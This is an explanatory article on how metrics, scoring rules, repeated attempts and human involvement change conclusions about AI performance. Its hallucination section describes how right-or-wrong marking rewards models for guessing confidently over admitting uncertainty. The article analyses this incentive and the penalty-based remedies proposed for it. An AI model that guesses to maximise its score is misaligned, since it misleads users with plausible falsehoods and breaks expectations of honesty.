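# How the choice of metric, and of assisted or unaided scoring, changes conclusions about AI performance

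## What goes into an evaluation score

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system a set of tasks, marks its responses and reports the result, usually as a single number. Most of the systems tested are language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This lets them answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of marking them, so that different people can run it on different systems and compare the results. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers and regulators use them to judge what a system is fit for.

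An AI system can score very differently on what looks like the same test. In July 2025, just after that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that AI capability varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help a tool gets and with how people report the results. He said people are tempted to treat it as "a singular quantity".

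### The parts of a score

A score has seven parts: the tasks, the test-taker, the conditions (tools, time, attempts, help), the scoring rule that turns each response into points, the method of combining those points, the comparison, and the claim based on the result. The olympiad is a convenient example because its organisers specify nearly all of these. The tasks are six problems, and the test-taker is one student. The conditions are pen and paper, four and a half hours on each of two days, and no talking to teammates or the team leader, though a student may ask an invigilator about the wording of a question. Each problem is marked out of seven, the points are added to give a total out of 42, and the organisers compare that total with a medal threshold, which for gold in 2025 was 35. The claim is that a gold medallist is an exceptionally strong problem-solver for their age.

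OpenAI and Google DeepMind then announced that unreleased models of theirs had solved five of the six problems, which would have been enough for gold. The problems and the threshold were the same as for the students, but the conditions the models worked under were only partly known, unlike the students'. In *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, a 2025 opinion article in Scientific American, the mathematician Emily Riehl pointed out that such models often write several solutions and submit the one they grade highest, as if a group of students had worked separately and handed in only their best script. The olympiad's president said that the organisation could not validate how much computing the models used or whether any human had been involved. None of this makes the proofs wrong, and models have improved a great deal since.

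A benchmark's name may not even show which tasks a model was scored on. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems. The figure is the model's accuracy on only the advanced-mathematics portion of one version, MATH-500, in the collection of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The paper proposes recording every score as a path from the family of benchmarks down to the scoring rule.

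Evaluations often test agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, choosing their own next action and using tools such as a web browser. An agent combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, its memory and a loop for acting, so an agent's score reflects both. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether an agent can reproduce published research results. A researcher then found that the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Because the fixes and the new scaffold were introduced together, the two scores don't show how much each contributed.

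Conditions also include settings that few readers would think of as help, such as how long a model may reason before it answers. Testers adjust these settings and the wording of their instructions to bring out what a model can do, a practice they call elicitation. Elicitation is legitimate, but it can inflate a score if testers tune on the same questions they use for the reported score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, lists this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends using separate questions for tuning and for the final score.

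The evaluator then combines the results into a score. If a system attempts every task five times, the evaluator can average the attempts' scores, take the majority answer, or count the task as solved when any attempt succeeds. These methods can give different scores for the same responses. Across tasks, an average describes typical performance, but someone worried about accidents may care more about the worst result.

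The AI's score is usually compared with a human score, called the human baseline. Researchers seldom report the conditions under which the baseline was measured. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated how much time the people had. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a low human score means the questions were hard or the people were rushed.

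The remaining component is the claim about what the test measures. This claim depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. A multiple-choice science exam may measure recall well but scientific reasoning poorly, and careful marking can't fix that.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, says that reports should include a sample question and state the number of questions, the grading method, the elicitation method and the number of experts behind any human baseline. Common practice falls well short of this. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. Where several organisations had reported results for the same combination, their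 scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

### Who does the task, and who helps

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes the machine learning convention of calling a problem solved when the best system, working by itself, beats a human baseline. The human in this comparison also works alone. There are four arrangements to distinguish.

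**AI alone** means that no human helps the system during the task, although people wrote the instructions and built the scaffold beforehand.

**Guided AI** means that the system does the task, but a person supplies hints, subtasks or corrections, or selects among its outputs. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes such a system for mathematical research. When the agent gets stuck, it produces a readable report. A mathematician adds instructions or corrections to the report, and the agent continues without starting over. A system described as autonomous can also be guided. At the highest level of autonomy in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), an agent runs its own experiments for hours or days, but periodic human review and course correction are still integral to the process.

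**Human alone** means a person without AI, but the term doesn't specify what other tools the person has. Olympiad students get pen and paper. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want people in this condition to have web search, documentation and whatever else they would normally use, because taking those away would exaggerate the AI's contribution. Either choice is defensible, but a report has to state which one it made.

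**Human with AI** means that a person does the task with an AI system available and is responsible for the result. In the largest group of studies in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), one AI advises one person, who makes the decision (18 studies, 34%). In one of these studies, the person estimates the price of a house, sees the AI's prediction, and then gives a final estimate.

The difference between guided AI and human with AI depends on who is responsible for the result, which published descriptions don't always make clear. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on "human-AI teams", covers 27 records in which one human kept the final decision. Eighteen described their results in terms of an individual, and nine did not. Responsibility is even harder to determine in data from ordinary use. Anthropic publishes a figure for the longest tasks that succeed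 in real user sessions with its models. This figure doesn't describe the models alone because, as Kulveit and colleagues note, the users chose tasks that suited the AI, corrected its output and solved some of the subtasks themselves.

The word "assisted" is therefore ambiguous. An "assisted score of 80%" may be the AI's score after a person gave it hints, or a person's score after the AI gave them advice. Likewise, "unaided" may mean that the AI had no help from a person or that the person had no help from AI. Strictly, "uplift" is the change in a person's result caused by access to AI, and the best way to estimate it is to give AI to some people at random and withhold it from others, but organisations use the term more loosely. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND has applied it to any gain in human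 performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute has tied it to misuse by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for improvement between versions of a model, with no human performance involved. The paper also finds that many capability thresholds, the levels of ability that developers and regulators watch for, refer to automating expert-level work without specifying whether the expert in the comparison has AI too.

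### One table, three headlines

Take an invented test of 100 cases, say medical scans that either show a tumour or don't. Each correct reading earns one point.

| Who reads the 100 scans | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 70 | 30 |
| AI alone | 85 | 15 |
| Human with AI | 80 | 20 |

A journalist could accurately report from the table that the AI outscores doctors 85 to 70, that using the AI raises doctors' scores from 70 to 80, or that adding a doctor to the AI lowers the score from 85 to 80. In the usual terms, the table shows augmentation, because doctors with AI outperform doctors alone, but not synergy, because they don't also outperform the AI alone.

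The right comparison depends on the decision. A hospital considering handing its scans over to software should compare the software's score alone (85) with the doctors' score alone (70). If its doctors will keep reading scans regardless, the useful comparison is between doctors using the software (80) and doctors alone (70). If the software already works alone and someone proposes adding a doctor's check, the comparison is 80 with 85. A table without the AI-alone row shows only that the software raises doctors' scores by 10 points. This is one reason Vaccaro, Song and colleagues want all three rows measured. Another is that without the AI-alone row, nobody can tell real collaboration from a person passing on the model's answers.

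Counting errors instead of correct answers again changes how the results come across. Doctors using the AI make 20 errors, which is a third fewer than the 30 doctors make alone but a third more than the 15 the AI makes alone.

A doctor using the AI can score lower than the AI alone because the doctor has to decide on each scan whether to overrule it. Suppose the AI reads 85 of 100 scans correctly, and the doctor wrongly overrules it on 10 of those but catches 5 of its 15 mistakes. The doctor's score is then 75 + 5 = 80. A doctor who wrongly overrules the AI on only 5 scans and catches none of its mistakes also scores 80. The first doctor catches some mistakes but needs to overrule the AI less often, while the second only adds errors, yet both get the same score in the table.

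A hundred scans is also a small sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The AI read 15 more of these 100 scans correctly than the doctor did, but the gap on scans in general could be different, because chance affects which cases are chosen. If each row came from its own random sample of 100, the 95% margin of error would be about 11.4 points on the 15-point gap, 11.9 on the 10-point gap and 10.5 on the 5-point gap, so only the gap behind "the AI beats people" would be larger than its margin. Using the same scans for every row usually narrows the margins. With the 10 wrong overrulings and 5 catches above, the margin on the 5-point loss falls to about 7.5, which is still too wide to rule out no loss.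 And if "the human" is a single doctor, the score of 70 is only weak evidence about other doctors.

The numbers are made up, but the ordering isn't unusual. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.39. Combinations did better than the stronger party alone when that was the human, but worse when it was the AI. The systems in those experiments are now old. In a more recent reanalysis, *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) found that in all six clinical settings they covered, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone, as in the table. On a coding benchmark designed with collaboration in mind,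 the combination did better than either alone.

Khosravi and Huo conclude that a joint workflow is worth keeping only if it beats both the person alone and the AI alone. That seems right when both alternatives are available. If a doctor must sign off on every scan, AI alone isn't an option, and a gain from 70 to 80 over the doctor alone is a good reason to buy the software.

### Can do, usually does, and changes for people

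People often disagree about scores because they want to know different things. Some want to know what a system can do, some what it usually does, and others what changes when people use it. The International Network's guide likewise treats tests of capability, tests of propensity (how likely a system is to behave in a certain way) and studies of human uplift as separate kinds of evaluation, each with its own methods.

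A system that proves a hard theorem once in fifty attempts can prove it, but not reliably. That success rate may be enough for a mathematician with a dependable way to check proofs, but it would be useless in a system that handles refunds. Anthropic describes how the same task can test both capability and reliability at different times. While an agent is new, developers use the task to find out whether the agent can do it at all. Once the agent nearly always succeeds, they keep running the task to make sure that it still does so reliably.

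If the AI had one attempt at each scan, its 85 in the invented table is evidence of what it usually does under those conditions. If it had ten attempts and only the best counted, it might have scored 95. That is closer to what it can do, but is only useful in practice to someone who can recognise the right answer among the ten. The rise from 70 to 80 is evidence of what changes for doctors when they use the AI. Nobody could have worked out that rise from the AI's own score of 85, which is also what a doctor who simply copied the AI would have scored.

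Measuring that change takes real participants, which is slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this. They would keep standalone benchmarks as a cheap first screen, then test with simulated people, and save tests with real participants mostly for systems close to release.

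## Partial credit, all-or-nothing marking and penalties for guessing

Evaluators have to decide how to score a contract summary that covers 54 of the 55 points it should, a sum with one wrong digit, or an answer of "I don't know" when a model is asked for someone's birthday. Two evaluators who choose different rules can mark the same responses without error and still disagree about how fast models are improving, or about which of two models is better.

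### Why steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose a task has L steps, and a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The system's average score is p if the marker gives credit for each correct step, but p^L if the marker gives credit only when all the steps are right.

| Chance that each step is right | Partial credit | All 10 steps right | All 55 steps right |
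|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 11% | under 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 35% | 0.3% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% | 6% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 58% |

Raising per-step reliability, p, from 0.80 to 0.99 adds 19 points under partial credit, but nearly 80 points when all ten steps must be right. Most of the all-or-nothing gain comes when p is already high. An extra percentage point of reliability per step adds about 0.02 points to the all-or-nothing score at p = 0.50, but more than 6 points at p = 0.95. Someone who watches only that score as p rises steadily will see almost no change for a long time and then a rapid climb.

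*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that a score with a cut-off can jump even when the underlying quantity changes only in tiny increments, whereas a continuous score of the same quantity changes gradually. Under the formula, a system must get 93.3% of steps right to complete half of its ten-step tasks, and 98.7% to complete half of its 55-step tasks.

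This assumes that mistakes are independent, but in practice they often cluster, because some tasks are harder than others and an early mistake can cause later ones. If a system with p = 0.90 made all its mistakes on one task in ten, it would complete 90% of its tasks rather than 35%. The partial-credit score alone doesn't determine the all-or-nothing score, so it's worth reporting both.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

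The best-known argument about these marking choices concerns models several generations old. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They and others had seen performance on some tasks stay near zero as models grew and then rise sharply. If this can happen with arithmetic, it might also happen with a dangerous ability, and developers would get no warning.

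Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden jumps in ability seen as models grow came mainly from the marking. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its loss measures how badly it predicts the next one. Loss usually falls smoothly as models get bigger, so the chance of producing the right token, e^(−loss), rises smoothly. But exact match gives a point only if the whole answer is right, so the chance of getting the point is the chance of producing one right token raised to the power of the answer's length in tokens.

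Suppose five models each attempt a ten-token answer, and each model is ten times the size of the one before and has half the loss, from 0.8 for the smallest to 0.05 for the largest. The expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily, from 5.5 to 3.3, 1.8, 1.0 and 0.5. The chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, 14%, 37% and 61%. On a chart of exact-match scores, the two smallest models would appear unable to do the task, and the other three increasingly able.

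Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the answer was four or five digits long. When the researchers marked the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed, inserted or deleted to reach the right answer, the improvement was smooth, so the difference came from the metric.

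They also gave the models many more questions. The lowest nonzero score on a 100-question test is 1%, and a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will score zero about nine times out of ten. With the larger test, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly in line with p^L.

For other model families, the team used published results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled there appeared under two of the 39 metrics, exact match and "multiple choice grade". The latter gives one point if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and none otherwise, so with two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 takes the grade from 0 to 1. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench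 tasks use those two metrics. A second check, on LaMDA, a Google model family whose outputs were available, doesn't have this problem. The team replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which depends on the probability itself, and the jumps disappeared. The team also produced "emergent" abilities in small image-processing networks by choosing a metric that changes abruptly enough.

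One reply is that an all-or-nothing metric is often the right one. An invoice with one wrong digit is still wrong, even though edit distance would score it as nearly correct. Benchmarks of professional work have been moving towards all-or-nothing marking. Harvey LAB-AA tests agents on legal work, with a checklist of 44 to 90 criteria per task and a median of 55. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the benchmark's headline score used to be the share of criteria met. It is now the share of pieces of work that meet every criterion, and any work that contains a material hallucination, such as a claim that contradicts the case documents, gets zero.

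Artificial Analysis also reports how often work misses at most one criterion, and at most two, because the strict score treats a document that missed one criterion the same as a document that missed all of them. The differences can be large. If an agent met each of 55 criteria independently 98% of the time, it would get a perfect result on 33% of tasks, miss at most one criterion on 70%, and miss at most two on 90%. A lawyer who intends to check the draft anyway might reasonably go by the last figure, and a firm that wants to send documents out unread should go by the first. (CentaurEval, a benchmark for people and AI working together, also has a gap between full and partial passes.)

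Some scoring rules combine partial credit with all-or-nothing marking. In AutomationBench-AA, which tests agents on office software, an agent earns credit for each objective it completes but gets zero for the task if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. This seems sensible to methodologists because half-finished work can still be useful, but three correctly sent emails don't make up for a deleted customer record.

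Researchers have also found jumps that survive a smooth measure. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites work by Du and colleagues, who found that performance on certain tasks rises sharply once a model's loss in its initial training falls below a particular level, whether or not the metric is continuous. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes results in which the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of a training run, determines whether a model acquires an ability, with few runs falling in between. Averaging across such runs can hide a real jump. If two runs in ten succeed at one model size, five at the next and eight at the one after, the average climbs gradually from 20% to 80%, even though each run either can or can't do the task.

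*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked continuous properties of a small model's output during training, including word length and vocabulary, and found that several changed abruptly at the same time. These changes can't be an artefact of exact-match scoring, because the measures had no pass mark. But the original question was about differences between smaller and larger finished models, so Schaeffer and colleagues could be right about GPT-3's arithmetic even if individual models do learn some things suddenly.

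The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in behaviour but not all, and that it is not yet known which jumps reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a jump. *Emergence* (2025), which approaches the subject from physics, notes that researchers still lack agreed metrics that show clear discontinuities, and that in physics a true discontinuity exists only in an infinitely large system.

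A smooth measure would have let forecasters predict the jump only if they had chosen it in advance and known how it related to success on the whole task. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the mirage paper hadn't fully dispelled the idea of emergence. The practical advice is less controversial. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that before claiming emergence, researchers should try a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones (pooling them can create an apparent threshold), vary the prompts, remove worked examples from them, and look for internal measures that change before the visible jump. A developer who wants early warning of a dangerous ability should track success on individual steps, since it can improve for a long time before whole-task success does.

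### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

Models can decline to answer, but most scoring rules treat "I don't know" like a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, declining guarantees zero, while any guess that might be right has an expected score above zero. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by never declining, however unsure it is.

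Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong marking and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

Their remedy is a penalty, announced in the question. The evaluator picks a confidence threshold t and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. A model whose chance of being right is c then expects to score

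c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) A threshold of zero brings back ordinary marking.

Exam boards have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples. On a question with five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point makes a blind guess score zero on average, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0.2.

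Here is an invented example with 100 questions. Model A answers everything, while model B declines 35 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 | −60 |
| Model B | 55 | 10 | 35 | 55 | 45 | 25 |

A leads by five points on accuracy, and B leads by 25 on the penalised score at t = 0.5. A can be read as a version of B that has to guess. On the 35 questions that B declined, A got 5 right and 30 wrong, a success rate of one in seven. Those guesses raise the penalised score only if t is below one in seven, or about 0.14, which is also where the ranking flips. A buyer who thinks a wrong answer does more than a sixth as much harm as a right answer does good should therefore prefer B.

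With a penalty as harsh as the one at t = 0.9, though, A scores −300 and B scores −35, so a model that declined every question would beat both. Applying such a penalty without warning can be unfair, because a model that knew about it could have declined more often. The result is therefore not necessarily a fault in the rule itself.

Two OpenAI models, both now out of date, were much like A and B. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would put the older model slightly ahead, because accuracy treats wrong and declined answers the same. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives −51 for the older model and −4 for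 the newer one.

Subtracting wrong answers from right ones isn't new either. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) used the same calculation, called "effective reliability", which other researchers had introduced earlier. It also scored the decision to decline by checking whether the model would otherwise have been wrong. If B would have given the same answers as A to the questions it declined, it was right to decline 30 of those 35 questions (86%), and it declined 30 of the 40 questions it would have got wrong (75%). These measures distinguish a model that declines mainly when it would be wrong from one that simply declines often, which the penalised score alone can't always do.

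Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties. They think a few specialised hallucination tests will make little difference while hundreds of other tests reward guessing. Their mathematics shows how a test-taker should answer to maximise points. They also claim that hallucinations persist because developers pursue benchmark scores. This is plausible, but it rests on the mathematical argument and the count of ten benchmarks. They didn't test it by changing a scoring rule, retraining a model and measuring the result. They also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, because some errors are much worse than others, and a model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question.

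### Calibration and the Brier score

A model can attach a probability to its answer instead of declining to respond. An evaluator can then check calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match what happens. Kalai and colleagues, following the statistician Philip Dawid, use the example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability they forecast.

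Someone who looked up how often it rains in their town and forecast that figure every day would be well calibrated but would know too little to be much use. The Brier score takes account of both calibration and knowledge. For a question with two possible outcomes, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Averaged over all questions, it runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (certain and wrong every time), and always saying 50% gives 0.25.

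Take three invented models that each get 60 of 100 questions right.

| | Stated confidence | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% on every answer | Yes | 0.24 |
| Model Y | 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | Yes | 0.15 |
| Model Z | 100% on every answer | No | 0.40 |

X, Y and Z have the same accuracy. The Brier score and the penalty rule both rank Y first because its confidence better indicates which of its answers are likely to be right. At t = 0.75, Y answers only the 50 questions it is confident about and scores 45 − 3 × 5 = 30. X is never confident enough to answer, so it scores 0. Z answers every question and scores 60 − 3 × 40 = −60.

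A model also gets the best (lowest) expected Brier score by stating its actual confidence. If its confidence that an answer is right is q and it states f, its expected score is (f − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on f, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when f = q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

Few people want a chatbot to put a percentage on every sentence, so Kalai and colleagues propose testing what they call behavioural calibration, which needs no stated probabilities. The evaluator asks the same questions with different announced thresholds and checks whether the model answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and declines when it isn't. When penalties are unannounced, the ranking of two models with the same knowledge but different rates of guessing depends on which one happens to match the evaluator's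 undisclosed preference. Announcing the threshold avoids this problem.

Charts from 2023 show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training on text. Kalai and colleagues say that models may lose this calibration after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred responses.

### A leaderboard that penalises errors

The most prominent current test with a penalty is Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which aims to measure both whether a model can recall facts and whether it declines to answer when it can't. The original version had 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences, which models had to answer from memory. The main score, on a scale from −100 to 100, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts a point for a wrong answer and gives zero for a refusal. This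 is the rule above with t = 0.5.

| Results as of | First on accuracy | First on the penalised score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | Claude 4.1 Opus (4.8) |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (57%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (33) |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (67%) | GPT-6 Astra (44) |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (79%) | Claude Fable 5.2 (67) |

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched *AA-Omniscience*, only three models scored above zero, meaning the rest gave more wrong answers than right ones. The clearest reordering is from April 2026, when Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first on accuracy but third on the penalised score. Its accuracy of 57% and penalised score of 20 imply that it got about 37% of the questions wrong and so hardly ever declined to answer. The lead was much narrower in September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. With 6,000 questions, the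 95% margin of error on scores like these is about 2 points, so the two models were close to a tie.

In the latest results, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the penalty no longer changes which model ranks first. This version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Removing them lowered most models' scores, so the top score's rise from 44 to 67 probably understates the improvement.

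A third measure on the same leaderboard, the hallucination rate, gives yet another order. Artificial Analysis defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including refusals and partial answers. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2's scores imply that it gets about 12% of all questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% that it doesn't get right. It answers the most questions correctly, but its other responses are much more likely than the Gemini models' to be wrong answers rather than refusals or partial answers.

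The hallucination rate is easy to misuse by itself. In September a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can achieve such a rate, however little it knows, by declining nearly every question it can't answer. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall Intelligence Index, with weights of 10% and 5%. This partly meets the request of Kalai and colleagues, because a penalty for wrong answers now affects a mainstream ranking, but it lacks the announced threshold they asked for. The prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but not how much better, so a model that answers whenever it is 40% sure will lose points without clearly disobeying the prompt.

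A "hallucination rate" needs a definition each time it is reported. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% about two hours after publication. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available model's performance. Days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model's rate at 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis used different evaluations, so neither's figures refute the other's. The choice of denominator alone can make a large difference. Model B's 10 wrong answers are 10% of all the questions, 15% of the questions it answered, and 22% of the questions it didn't get right.

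## Repeated attempts, time limits and reliability

The scoring rules described so far apply to one response per question. But language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Two models can swap ranks depending on how an evaluator counts these mixed results.

### Four ways to count repeated attempts

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Under majority voting, the model answers k times and the evaluator scores only its most common answer.

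In a hypothetical comparison, Model A always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while Model B solves each task on 40% of attempts.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

B's pass@10 is 1 − 0.6^10, or about 0.99, and its pass^5 is 0.4^5, or about 0.01. A leads on single attempts, but B leads 0.64 to 0.50 when each model gets two.

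Pass@k suits a search with a reliable checker, so a mathematician with proof-checking software should choose B. For an unattended service, where nobody catches mistakes, pass^k is the more suitable metric. A is better for such a service, provided its owner knows which half of the tasks to give it.

When right answers are rare, the checker has to reject nearly all wrong ones. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If B keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, that answer is right 93% of the time. A model that solves a hard problem on only 1% of attempts has a pass@1000 of nearly 100%, but with the same checker its first accepted answer is right only 17% of the time.

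Majority voting needs no checker, but it does need answers that can be compared, such as numbers. How much it helps depends on how often the wrong answers agree. If B votes five times and its wrong answers never agree with each other, the right answer wins 66% of the time, counting ties as failures. If B makes the same mistake every time it is wrong, the right answer wins only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt.

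To measure pass@k, an evaluator could run a model k times on each task and see whether anything passed, but the result would be noisy. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen and colleagues at OpenAI instead took a larger number of samples, n, counted the successes, c, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. The matching estimate for pass^k, the share of choices that contain only successes, comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*:

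pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

If a model succeeds in 4 of 10 samples on a task, pass@3 is 1 − 20/120, or 83%, and pass^3 is 4/120, or 3%. The evaluator computes both for each task, then averages each metric across tasks.

The shortcut of putting the observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k consistently underestimates pass@k, as Chen and colleagues showed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the correct formula, but its pass@10 of about 0.94 for 50 successes in 200 samples matches the shortcut's result (0.944) rather than the formula's (0.948). The difference is small with 200 samples, but with 10 the shortcut turns the 83% above into 78%.

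Applying the shortcut to an average over tasks causes a much larger error. Model A's average success rate is 50%, so the shortcut gives a pass@10 of 99.9% and a pass^5 of 3%. Both are actually 50%, because A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

The formula also assumes that the samples are separate attempts at the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that treat the test cases for one program as if they were attempts. If a program passes nine of its ten tests, putting n = 10, c = 9 and k = 2 into the formula gives a score of 100%, although the program is faulty.

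Yao and colleagues designed τ-bench for customer service, where reliability matters. An agent handles requests such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, following the company's rules, while a language model plays the customer. The evaluator then compares the company's final database with the state it should be in. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Models have improved greatly since, but even an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of only 43%.

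### Does training add ability or only raise pass@1?

The choice between pass@1 and pass@k is central to a dispute about how developers train models to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Many researchers believed this taught models new ways to reason.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their base models, the versions from before this training. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt or a few, but the base models solved more of the problems when each had enough attempts. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. They concluded that this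 training had made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, and had often narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, did add new patterns of reasoning.

One objection is that pass@k rewards luck when k is large. If a model can narrow the answer to 20 plausible numbers and then guesses among them, it will almost certainly hit the right one within 256 attempts. A base model may therefore appear to solve a problem without having a sound method. This is less of a concern for programming tasks with thorough tests, because a guessed program is unlikely to pass them.

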